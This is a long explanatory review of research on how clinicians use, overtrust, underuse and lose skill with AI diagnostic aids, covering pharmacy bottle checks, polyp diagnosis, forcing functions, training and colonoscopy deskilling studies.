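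The balance would be less favourable in a real pharmacy, where wrong bottles are much rarer. If 15 of every 1,000 bottles were wrong and the AI's advice was always right, the same rates would lead to about 50 extra needless rejections and less than one extra error caught. The extra rejections could still be worthwhile, because rechecking a bottle takes seconds and the wrong drug can kill.

The effect on time is unclear. Pharmacists with the histogram decided 0.3 to 1.9 seconds faster than those without it, but they were seven years younger on average. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025) analysed the same pharmacists' eye movements and found that those with the histogram looked longer at the photograph of the filled bottle (a median of 0.92 seconds, compared with 0.80). Tsai and colleagues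 read this as extra mental work and favour the simpler display, while Lester and colleagues favour the histogram. With 15 people in each group, the trial is too small to settle which display is better.

Endoscopists make a similar decision when they judge by eye whether a bowel polyp is harmless or could become cancer. In *Appropriate trust in artificial intelligence for the optical diagnosis of colorectal polyps*, van der Zander, Roumans and colleagues (2024) had 23 endoscopists diagnose 60 polyps, first alone and then with an AI prediction. Accuracy rose from 69.3% to 76.6%. Some predictions came with a calibrated score from 0 (benign) to 100 (cancerous or precancerous).

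Adding the score made endoscopists less likely to follow the AI, except when the score was above 60. The scale may partly explain this. A score of 5 means the AI rates the polyp as almost certainly benign, but the number looks like low confidence. Endoscopists may also be warier of advice to call a polyp harmless.

The endoscopists initially disagreed with the AI 501 times and switched to its answer in 183 of those cases. They made the right choice between their own answer and the AI's in only 48.7% of disagreements, about what would be expected by chance, although van der Zander and colleagues describe appropriate trust as common. If all 23 endoscopists diagnosed every polyp and never changed an answer that the AI agreed with, the published figures imply that they accepted right advice about 40% of the time and rejected wrong advice about 70% of the time. The AI alone would have been right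 on about 85% of the polyps. Underreliance was therefore the bigger problem, and the confidence score mostly made the endoscopists more reluctant to accept the AI's advice.

A trial registration listed by Syfrah describes a test of the same idea during colonoscopies. The AI shows its probability in one arm and only its classification in the other.

### When the tool withholds its answer

Software could also withhold its prediction when it is likely to be wrong, an approach researchers call selective prediction. Developers usually estimate the benefit by simulation, assuming that clinicians who are told the AI has abstained will be as accurate on those cases as they are without AI.

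In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on 259 US hospital clinicians. As in Jabbour's 2023 experiment, the written cases described patients with sudden breathing failure, who could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Clinicians decided whether to treat each condition, first for three patients without AI and then for six with it. One group saw all the AI's predictions. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of any wrong prediction.

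For conditions the AI got wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its prediction. Withholding the prediction recovered part of that loss. However, clinicians who saw a message in place of the prediction left significantly more conditions untreated than they had without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their own practice.

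The clinicians in that group may have taken the message as a hint that the condition was absent, much as readers seem to take an unmarked mammogram as normal. They had all ticked a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be more harmful than overtreatment in this illness.

A hospital's own software would probably do worse. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide what to hide, so the AI withheld every wrong prediction and few right ones. The hospital's software would have to rely on its own confidence, so it would still show wrong predictions made with high confidence.

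Another option is to refer a case for further testing whenever the clinician and the AI disagree. *Implementation Strategies to Optimize Diagnostic Accuracy of Computer-Assisted Optical Polyp Diagnosis* (Oleksiw, Djinbachian and von Renteln, 2025) proposes this for polyps of 5 mm or less. The endoscopist's diagnosis would replace laboratory analysis only if the AI agreed with it.

The likely gain is modest. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, describe a study of real-time diagnosis in which experienced endoscopists were right on 75.2% of polyps and the AI on 71.6%. Even when the two agreed, they were right only 78.1% of the time, and the laboratory would still have to examine every polyp they disagreed on. Baydili and colleagues also cite a pooled analysis of 11 studies, in which AI help reduced wrong diagnoses of tiny polyps by about 12%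 but didn't increase the share of these polyps that endoscopists diagnosed with high confidence. The help might therefore not save much laboratory work.

Agreement is also weaker evidence if the endoscopist saw the AI's answer before deciding, because some of it may just be deference.

### Who answers first

Users who answer before seeing the AI's answer avoid anchoring on it, but they may then stick to their own answer despite good advice. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust*, Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) cite one experiment in which physicians diagnosed more accurately when they answered first, and another in which veterinary radiologists did better when they saw the AI's answer first. The radiologists who answered first rarely changed their minds. In the dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues, the order made almost no difference to accuracy.

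*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders in a more elaborate design. Seventy US physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to act as a collaborator. In one group, the AI gave its opinion first. In the other, the physicians wrote down their own diagnoses and next steps, then pasted them into the chat with the case. The AI then drew up a table of possible diagnoses, showing who had suggested each one, the points for and against it, and where the physician and the AI agreed and differed. Physicians could question the AI before giving a final answer.

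| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both orders clearly improved on conventional resources. The three-point difference between them could be due to chance, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points, so the result doesn't rule out that order matters. The AI-first group did a statistically significant 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score closest to patient care.

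The human-first group took slightly longer, averaging 688 seconds per case against 631. That difference could be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions. After physicians in the human-first group read the AI's opinion, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

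The AI's second opinion wasn't independent either. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, even though the researchers had told it to disregard them, compared with 3% when it went first. This may help explain why the AI-first group did better on the final decisions, since an AI that repeats the physician's ideas has less to add. Software could still have the physician answer first and avoid this problem by having the AI produce its own answer before it receives the physician's.

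The trial can't show how much the comparison table helped, because no group used the same AI without it. Everett and colleagues point to an earlier trial with the same cases, in which ordinary GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' scores. But a third of the physicians in that trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new one, so experience may explain some of the improvement. The AI also left out the table in 10% of the human-first cases. Because its answers were usually good, the trial provides little evidence about which order protects physicians from its errors.

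A less demanding form of human-first work shows the AI's answer only when it differs from the user's. Kim and colleagues tried this with 50 pharmacists on the bottle-checking task. If the AI's answer matched the pharmacist's decision, nothing appeared. Otherwise, a message prompted the pharmacist to confirm or change the decision.

The researchers analysed 1,031 of these challenges, and 837 disputed a correct decision. The pharmacists were right about 95% of the time, while the researchers had lowered the AI's accuracy to about 79%, so most disagreements came from AI errors. At the AI's usual accuracy of 98.5%, only about one challenge in five would be mistaken, assuming that the pharmacists' error rate stayed the same and that the two made their errors independently. A hospital considering such alerts should therefore compare the software's accuracy with that of the staff who will receive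 them.

Mistaken challenges also lowered trust, which pharmacists rated from 0 to 100 after each bottle. When the AI wrongly disputed a correct decision to accept a bottle, trust fell by about 18 points. It fell by 16 points when the same kind of mistake was on the screen from the start. The difference is small, and Kim and colleagues did not measure in this paper whether pharmacists later ignored good advice.

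### Required checks before acceptance

Doctors used forced pauses long before AI. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites checklists, diagnostic "time-outs" and a rule that a doctor must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. These steps interrupt a quick judgement so that the doctor has to think it through.

In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of holding back AI advice in an experiment with 199 people, who chose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to answer before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more.

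The results in medicine are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. Three forcing steps did not reduce the bias that the AI's recommendations introduced, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to encourage physicians to check an AI's diagnosis. The screen showed the diagnosis next to four X-rays that physicians had confirmed as examples of it, and the user had to judge whether the patient's X-ray looked like them. In the experiment, 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays, three with each of four forms of support. The AI was right on two thirds of the images.

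| Support | Physician right when the AI was right | Physician right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| Diagnosis only | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and four example X-rays | 69% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, which is when checking matters, adding example X-rays produced no gain over showing the diagnosis alone. The five-point gain when the AI was right could easily be chance. Solomon and colleagues suggest that physicians relied on their own expertise when the AI was wrong, because they were about as accurate then as they were without AI. But their accuracy without AI was already too low to fall much, as with the primary care doctors in Xu's second experiment.

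The example X-rays always matched the AI's diagnosis, whether or not the diagnosis was correct, like the similar cases in Xu's experiments. The software also didn't require the physicians to compare the images.

In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu, 2024), 20 physicians in Japan each read 20 patient histories, each with an AI-generated list of ten possible diagnoses. They had three minutes per case to suggest up to three diagnoses of their own. Half of the physicians also had to say, for each case, whether the correct diagnosis was on the AI's list. The list included the correct diagnosis in ten of the 20 cases.

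Asking the question didn't improve accuracy. Physicians who had to answer it were right on 41.5% of cases, compared with 46% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. With ten people in each group, the study was designed to detect a gain of 15 percentage points and could have missed a smaller one.

The physicians' answers suggest why it didn't work. When the correct diagnosis was on the list, they said so 87% of the time, but when it was missing, they noticed only 36% of the time. They had no record of the AI's past errors or warning about the kinds of case it handled badly, so they had to judge its reliability from the same history they were already struggling to diagnose.

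Physicians found the right diagnosis more often when they had judged the list correctly (54.5% of cases, compared with 20.8%). This doesn't show that judging the list improves diagnosis, because a physician who recognises appendicitis can easily see whether it is on the list.

A required check therefore needs to give the user new evidence or a quick way to test the advice. As with explanations, checking the advice probably has to take less effort than solving the problem. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in all as the source of this condition. Comparing a pill's imprint with a picture meets the condition, but judging whether a list of diagnoses is complete doesn't.

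### When a check becomes a routine click

A check can also lose its effect with repetition. Solomon's experiment took 10 to 15 minutes, and the pharmacists in Lester's experiment spent about an hour on a task with far more AI errors than usual. People in a short experiment are still learning what the software does and know someone is watching.

In daily work, the incentives shift toward confirming AI answers without checking them. According to Lester and colleagues, the average US community pharmacy dispensed about 1,215 prescriptions a week in 2022, and their AI is normally right 98.46% of the time. A pharmacist who checked every answer would find it right about 1,196 times a week and wrong about 19 times. At five seconds each, the checks would take about an hour and 40 minutes. A pharmacist who clicked "confirm" without looking would almost always be right and would save most of that time.

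Hospitals have used drug safety alerts for decades, and a 2006 review led by Heleen van der Sijs found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Many overrides were reasonable because the doctor already knew about the risk. But a doctor who dismisses dozens of irrelevant alerts can easily dismiss an important one too.

Reactions to AI mistakes can fade even within a single experiment. In Kim's experiment, each further mistake lowered pharmacists' trust by about 0.4 points less than the one before. The pharmacists may have formed a stable view of the AI, which would be sensible, or they may have begun to pay less attention to its errors. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design experiments that follow people through repeated use.

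A hospital can make staff less likely to click through a required check out of habit by reserving it for cases where the software is unsure or a mistake would be serious. It can also ask users to enter something they have to look up, such as the imprint on the pill, instead of ticking a box. To test whether the check still works, the hospital could occasionally plant a wrong answer and intercept it before it reaches a patient. If staff catch far fewer planted errors after six months than in the first week, they have probably stopped checking.

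## Training, and loss of skill with long use

A required check does little good if the person doing it can't recognise a wrong answer. Hospitals and medical schools try to teach this in AI literacy courses, which cover how to interpret, question and use AI outputs. But people also catch errors through ordinary clinical skill. An endoscopist who can find polyps herself can notice when the software misses one, but she may get less practice when the software finds many of them for her.

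### What AI literacy courses teach

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* proposes competencies for three groups of people.

| Group | What they should be able to do |
|---|---|
| Clinicians | Interpret sensitivity, specificity, predictive values, AUC and calibration; notice when a model invents something or goes beyond its training data; check whether alerts work worse for some groups of patients; compare a vendor's claims with published tests |
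| Patients | Interpret a flagged result or a risk score; tell when a person needs to confirm an output; recognise that the output may not fit their own case; understand how their data may help train other AI |
| People who oversee AI | Interpret measures of fairness; understand methods of protecting privacy and their limits; turn legal requirements into technical safeguards |

Olga Tzortzatou Nanopoulou offers her framework as a hypothesis that still needs testing, and says that no validated test of these skills exists. The usual questionnaire on digital health literacy, from 2006, asks people to rate their own skills, which they tend to overrate. A hospital may therefore know that all its nurses have taken a course but not whether any of them can judge an alert.

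Training is more useful when it is specific. Teaching a nurse that AI models make mistakes is of little use because it doesn't tell her which alerts to doubt. It would help her more to learn where her own ward's tool fails, for example that it misses most young patients with sepsis, as Tuttle and colleagues found in Boston. Even then, she may not remember this when treating a feverish 28-year-old at three in the morning. She probably also needs practice on past cases, some with wrong alerts or none, in which she commits to a decision before learning what happened.

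### Trials in which everyone took the course

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 60 physicians in Pakistan, all trained in AI, including specific training on LLMs. The researchers then randomly gave half of them access to an LLM alongside their usual references, while the others had only the references. Everyone had 75 minutes for up to six written cases. Among the 58 who finished, the LLM users averaged 71.4% and the others 42.6%, and both groups took about the same time per case. Because both groups had been trained, the difference in scores does not show how much the training helped.

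The trial can't support the paper's conclusion that the result underscores a critical need for AI education, because both groups had the training. The gap between them measures the effect of access to the LLM. Untrained physicians with the same access might have scored 50% or the same 71%.

The US trial reviewed by Sánchez is a poor substitute for the missing group. Physicians in that trial who had taken no such course scored only two points higher with GPT-4 than without it, but they started more than 30 points higher than the physicians in Pakistan, so they had much less room to improve. The trained physicians in Pakistan still scored 11.5 points below the LLM working alone, so they seem not to have used a good deal of its correct advice.

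The same problem affects the trial by Qazi and colleagues, whose physicians followed planted errors after a 20-hour course that included how to write prompts. Their mistakes show that such a course doesn't fully protect against bad advice, but they might have made more without it. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, all 72 physicians had also had AI training, and the trial randomised a nudge meant to change their behaviour.

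In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) report a pilot with 185 second-year medical students and no comparison group. After a lecture on what AI can and can't do, the students ranked the possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94. Students who did badly at first improved most, partly because those who already had the right ranking couldn't improve.

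Students whose accuracy rose or fell reported more influence from the AI than students whose accuracy stayed the same. Hayden and colleagues take this as a sign that the students couldn't reliably tell helpful influence from harmful influence. They may be right, but the students rated how much the AI had influenced them, not whether it had led them to a better answer. The ratings mostly show that the students knew when the AI had changed their minds. It is not known whether the lecture kept any students from being among the 26.

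To measure the effect of a course, researchers would have to train some clinicians straight away and the rest a few months later, and test both groups in between with the same tool. Every clinician would still get the training. The test should include both right and wrong advice in known proportions, because if all the advice were wrong, a course that only made clinicians more suspicious would look like a success.

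### Warnings and practice on a tool's errors

In 2023 the psychologists Melina Kunar and Derrick Watson asked people to look for cancers in mammograms using software that was sometimes wrong. They told some participants about the software's drawbacks beforehand. A mild warning made no difference, but a stronger one with clearer instructions reduced overreliance. General warnings about fallibility can therefore work, though a brief, inconspicuous one probably won't.

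Seeing an automated aid make errors during training may do more to encourage checking than being told that errors can happen. In 2008 Elin Bahner and colleagues trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Some of them saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while the rest were only told that it could. Those who had seen errors later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly before accepting it, though still not completely. The experiment was small and its task was very different from medical work, but it separates the effect of experiencing errors from that of knowing about them, which the trials in Pakistan don't.

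Tutorials can also focus on a model's weak spots. In 2023 Hussein Mozannar and colleagues wrote software that finds the kinds of cases in which people rely on a model too much or too little, describes them in words, and lets users practise on examples with feedback. The tutorial raised people's accuracy by about 5% when they had to decide whether a blurred street scene contained a traffic light. It did not clearly help people who were answering questions with a chatbot. This may be because a category like "images taken at night" is easy to recognise, while the questions a chatbot gets wrong may have nothing obvious in common.

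Practice can teach people only about a model's systematic errors, because random errors have no pattern to learn. Software updates can also make what they learned outdated. If an endoscopist has learned to distrust the software on flat polyps, and an update fixes that fault, the distrust is no longer justified. The practice cases therefore have to change with the software version.

Medical writers have begun to recommend this kind of practice. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, for example, proposes simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice, a first assessment made without the AI, and a pause whenever the AI's output conflicts with the bedside findings. The paper doesn't test these proposals. A hospital that already plants wrong answers to see whether staff are checking could try the idea with little extra work, by showing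 each person afterwards which ones they missed and which clues they should have noticed.

### Teaching patients to question a chatbot

Patients lack medical training, and a short course won't teach them enough cardiology to see what is wrong with a chatbot's answer about chest pain. But a course can teach habits that don't depend on knowing the right answer, such as asking which causes would be dangerous and confirming any advice to wait.

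Lay people can learn to question health claims. In a trial published in 2017, Allen Nsangi and colleagues randomly assigned 120 primary schools in Uganda to teach children how to judge claims about treatments or to carry on as usual. The lessons covered mistakes such as believing that a remedy works because one person recovered after taking it. At the end of the term, 69% of the children who had the lessons passed a test of these skills, compared with 27% of the others. The effect was large, but it was measured with a written test soon after the lessons. The skill may not carry over to chatbot answers, which are longer and more fluent than the claims in a classroom exercise and appear to be about the reader personally.

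An experiment like Bean's could test whether a short lesson on what to tell a chatbot and which answers to confirm helps people make better decisions. Half of the participants would get the lesson, and the researchers would compare the two groups' decisions. They should also count how often people rejected good advice, because a patient who has learned only that chatbots produce false information may ignore correct advice to go to hospital.

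### Why a user's own skill matters

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people to deal with the cases it can't handle, while taking away the routine work that kept them able to do so. *Ontological deskilling* summarises the usual account of how this might happen in medicine: a clinician who hands a task to software loses repetition and correction, and the skill weakens. Researchers call this loss of skill deskilling.

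Loss of skill can be hard to notice while the software is running. Suppose an endoscopist working alone finds 75 of every 100 polyps, the software finds 90, and their misses are unrelated. The software misses 10, and she misses a quarter of those, so together they miss 2.5. If she later finds only 60 on her own, together they miss 4. Detection with the software falls only from 97.5% to 96%, which nobody is likely to notice, but the number of missed polyps rises by 60%. When the software is down, she misses 40 instead of 25.

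| Polyps missed per 100 | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| Before her skill declined | 2.5 | 25 |
| After her skill declined | 4 | 40 |

A fall in an endoscopist's results without AI could reflect a change of habit rather than a lost ability. She might still recognise a flat polyp perfectly well but search less carefully because she has grown used to waiting for a mark on the screen. That habit might reverse within days, whereas a lost ability would need relearning.

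### The Polish colonoscopy study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, measured how well doctors performed without AI in ordinary practice. Late in 2021, four Polish centres began using software that marks polyps during colonoscopy. They were in a trial in which the software came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so the same doctors still did many examinations without it.

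The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before and the three months after the software was introduced. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after its introduction. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged about 27 years' experience. The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

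| | Before the software arrived | Afterwards, software off | Afterwards, software on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues think constant AI support may have made the doctors less motivated and focused when working without it. They cite an earlier experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less while AI was on.

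Detection was lower than before even with the software on (last column of the table), which this explanation doesn't easily account for, because similar software has raised detection by about eight points in randomised trials. Perhaps the doctors' skill or effort fell so far that the software couldn't make up for it. But a change in the patients or the clinics could also have lowered both rates.

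The clinics had changed a good deal. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients who could be left on a waiting list may have been less likely to have adenomas, and busier doctors may have had less time to look. The study has no figures for how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they had less time. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, gave the workload and the new routines that often come with new technology as possible explanations. He also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months.

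Chance may also have exaggerated the fall. A group with an unusually high rate in one period tends to have a more ordinary one in the next, an effect called regression to the mean. The centre that started highest, at 39.7%, dropped by 12.1 points. The five female endoscopists dropped by 15.1 points and the 14 men by 2.9, but the women had started at 37.5% and the men at 25.2%, and both groups ended at 22.4%.

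The fall's effect on patients is also uncertain. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same before and after (0.062 and 0.063 per examination), but these are rare enough that the study could easily have missed a modest change.

If the effect is real, AI can look useful in a trial partly because working with it has made doctors' unaided results worse. Many trials compare colonoscopies with and without AI by the same doctors over the same months. In Poland, that comparison shows detection 2.9 percentage points higher with AI (25.3% against 22.4%). But detection with AI was still 3.1 points lower than detection in the months before the software arrived.

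The letters that followed disagreed more about what to call the findings than about the numbers. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer "skill reallocation". They argue that a doctor who lets software mark polyps can pay more attention to exposing every fold of the bowel, and that this is unsafe only if nobody maintains the skills needed when the software fails. The distinction is reasonable, but the study doesn't show that the doctors got better at anything else. Budzyń and colleagues, replying to the letters, called their own work "hypothesis-generating".

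### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial in which 13 endoscopists worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, performing 5,013 colonoscopies in all. The trial measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp judged by eye to be at least 5 mm. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

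| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using the AI than before. The less experienced doctors found more while they had it, but showed no sign of having learned from it. Their apparent gain in the last phase disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctors had done the examinations.

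This is good news, with some reservations. The figures for the experienced group are compatible with a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the fall seen in Poland. Those doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may have paid it little attention, in which case using it was unlikely to erode their skill. The less experienced doctors had on average 17 more months of practice by the last phase than in the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

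Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If attention drops only while AI is part of the routine, the drop would appear in the Polish study but not in the Norwegian one.

The Japanese results don't fit that explanation well. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers a centre that had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years, so its doctors also moved between working with and without it. Across 4,712 matched examinations, adenoma detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the AI arrived kept improving in the rooms without it, while weaker ones changed little. The study covered only one centre and left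 out novices, and the stronger doctors might have improved even more over the three years if they had never used AI.

A comment in the same journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), reports that in the Japanese data, the rooms without AI had higher detection rates for larger adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The comment suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. This seems unlikely to explain the difference in cancers, since most are big enough to see without help. More likely, patients at higher risk ended up in the rooms without AI despite the matching. That would weaken any comparison between the two sets of rooms, though it matters less for the trend over time within one set.

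A lasting loss of skill after a few months of using AI looks unlikely on present evidence. It is still unclear whether doctors search less carefully on days without it, because the Polish and Japanese studies had conflicting results and neither randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI. Nobody in these studies had used AI for longer than about three years, so the results can't show what happens over a career.

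### Students who may never acquire the skill

A student who has always had a chatbot may never build the kind of skill that an endoscopist with 27 years' experience could lose. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) discusses this risk as "never-skilling". It also mentions "misskilling", which could happen, for example, when a student learns a wrong pattern from a plausible wrong answer. A before-and-after study like the Polish one can't detect never-skilling, because the student has no earlier skill to compare with. Researchers need to compare these students with others who learned without AI, and test both groups without it.

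*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* randomly assigned 68 students to diagnose cases with or without an LLM. Those with it put the right diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. On one case the figures were 85.3% and zero. Because the first group still had the LLM when tested, only a later test without it would show how much they had learned from it, if anything.

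Surveys of AI dependence address the worry about loss of skill more directly, but they use weaker measures. Wei and Wang (2026), in *Association between generative AI dependence and medical students' clinical reasoning*, gave medical students questionnaires at three points. Students who reported more dependence on AI at the first point scored lower on critical thinking at the second and on clinical reasoning at the third. The standardised coefficient for reasoning was −0.32, so a student one standard deviation higher on dependence scored about a third of a standard deviation lower. The link between dependence and weaker critical thinking was smaller among students with more AI literacy.

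Wei and Wang measured clinical reasoning as a self-reported style of thinking. Students answered questions about how flexibly they think and how they organise medical information, but nobody tested whether they could diagnose a patient, as Wei and Wang acknowledge. The questionnaires may also overlap, since a student who says she feels inefficient without AI will probably not describe herself as an independent thinker a few months later.

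Wei and Wang spaced out their questionnaires, which is better than asking everything at once, because a survey done at a single time can't show whether dependence came before or after weak reasoning. But they measured reasoning only at the end, so students who were already struggling may have turned to AI more. Counts of how many students use AI are even weaker evidence. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* cites an Austrian survey in which 80% of 438 students had used AI for their studies or assignments, and warns against reading such figures as evidence of dependence or impaired reasoning.

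Ong and colleagues describe another survey with more encouraging results, in which Xin and colleagues studied 372 senior students who used AI on hospital rotations for 12 months under the supervision of experienced doctors. Students who engaged more with the AI later reported higher AI literacy, and those with higher AI literacy tended to score higher on critical thinking. These measures were also self-reported. The results are compatible with Wei and Wang's, because a student can use AI often without depending on it. For example, a student who works out her own diagnosis first and then asks the chatbot to criticize it would score high on engagement and low on dependence.

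Only one of the student studies that Ong and colleagues discuss was randomised. In it, Teng and colleagues gave 111 pre-clinical students 25 exam questions with no AI help, with correct explanations from an LLM, or with plausible but misleading ones. The correct explanations didn't improve accuracy, and the misleading ones lowered it. Students who saw misleading explanations also tended to be confident whether or not they were right. The study shows how easily wrong explanations mislead beginners during a test, but it didn't measure the effects of years of AI help.

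Some evidence also suggests that learning with AI does no harm, at least for finding polyps. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that trainees taught with AI later had better quality measures when working independently than trainees taught without it. The study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists, so one or two talented people could account for the difference.

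### Regular unaided practice and other remedies

The most common proposal is to switch the AI off from time to time. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend periods of routine work or simulation without it, and separate records of how well staff do with and without it. They also want hospitals to teach AI literacy, partly because of duties under the EU's AI Act. Another letter printed beside theirs recommends sessions without AI for trainees in particular. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* proposes periodic checks without AI on comparable cases, and warns that clinicians probably get most support on their hardest cases. If the clinicians who used AI most later do worse, the reason may be that their cases were harder, not that they lost skill.

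*Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* surveyed lung specialists in ten countries, who broadly supported measures against deskilling, although most worked where AI was still rare. The survey measured opinions, not performance. Mori told *Scientific American* that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now".

The Polish study unintentionally tested the simplest version, regular practice without AI, and the result is discouraging. After the software arrived, the doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without it, far more than any hospital is likely to schedule for practice, yet their unaided detection fell. If the fall was real, time without AI was not enough to prevent it. The Japanese doctors did a similar mix of colonoscopies with and without AI and showed no decline, which could mean that the unaided practice preserved their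 skill or that AI use would not have reduced it.

Practising without the AI may not help doctors much unless they get feedback. A doctor who misses a polyp with the AI off usually never finds out, so she can keep making the same mistake. The software could record its marks without displaying them, then show her afterwards what it had marked and she had not, although some of those marks would be false. This would let her practise the skill she needs when the AI is wrong and learn something about its errors.

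Doctors who practise without AI on real patients may miss polyps that it would have helped them find. The less experienced doctors in Norway found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 39.5% of examinations with AI and 31.9% before they had it, so switching it off for 100 patients might leave such a polyp undiscovered in seven or eight more of them. Practising on recorded examinations avoids this risk because the patient has already been examined, and an expert can mark every polyp in advance. A trial could randomly assign endoscopists who use AI every day to a monthly session with such recordings or to no extra practice, and compare how well they detect polyps without AI after a year.

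## When overruling the model does more harm than following it

An endoscopist who has kept her skills still has to decide when to trust her own judgment over the software. If the software is usually right when the two differ, overruling it will introduce more errors than it removes. Studies that count both following bad advice and rejecting good advice as mistakes show that doctors often reject good advice.

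### Correct advice that doctors rejected

Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet that can develop into cancer. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025), 22 endoscopists judged 96 videos of the condition with and without software that laid a heat map over suspicious areas. The table covers 1,034 pairs of judgements.

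| Judgement without AI | AI | Right with AI | Wrong with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 629 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 50 | 20 |
| Wrong | Right | 86 | 154 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 79 |

The software was right in 880 cases (85%). The endoscopists were right in 710 cases without it (69%) and 770 with it (74%). When using the software, they avoided 55 of its errors but gave a wrong answer in 165 cases (16%) where it was right, so they got 110 fewer cases right than the software did.

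The paper's abstract also says that 9% of initially correct diagnoses became wrong, but the table doesn't support that. The 9% is 11 of the 122 times an endoscopist's answer changed between right and wrong. Of the 710 diagnoses that were right without AI, 31 (4.4%) became wrong. Roser and colleagues suggest that endoscopists would have got about 16% more cases right if they had trusted the AI blindly, but the net gain would have been about 11 percentage points, because they would also have accepted the 55 errors they avoided.

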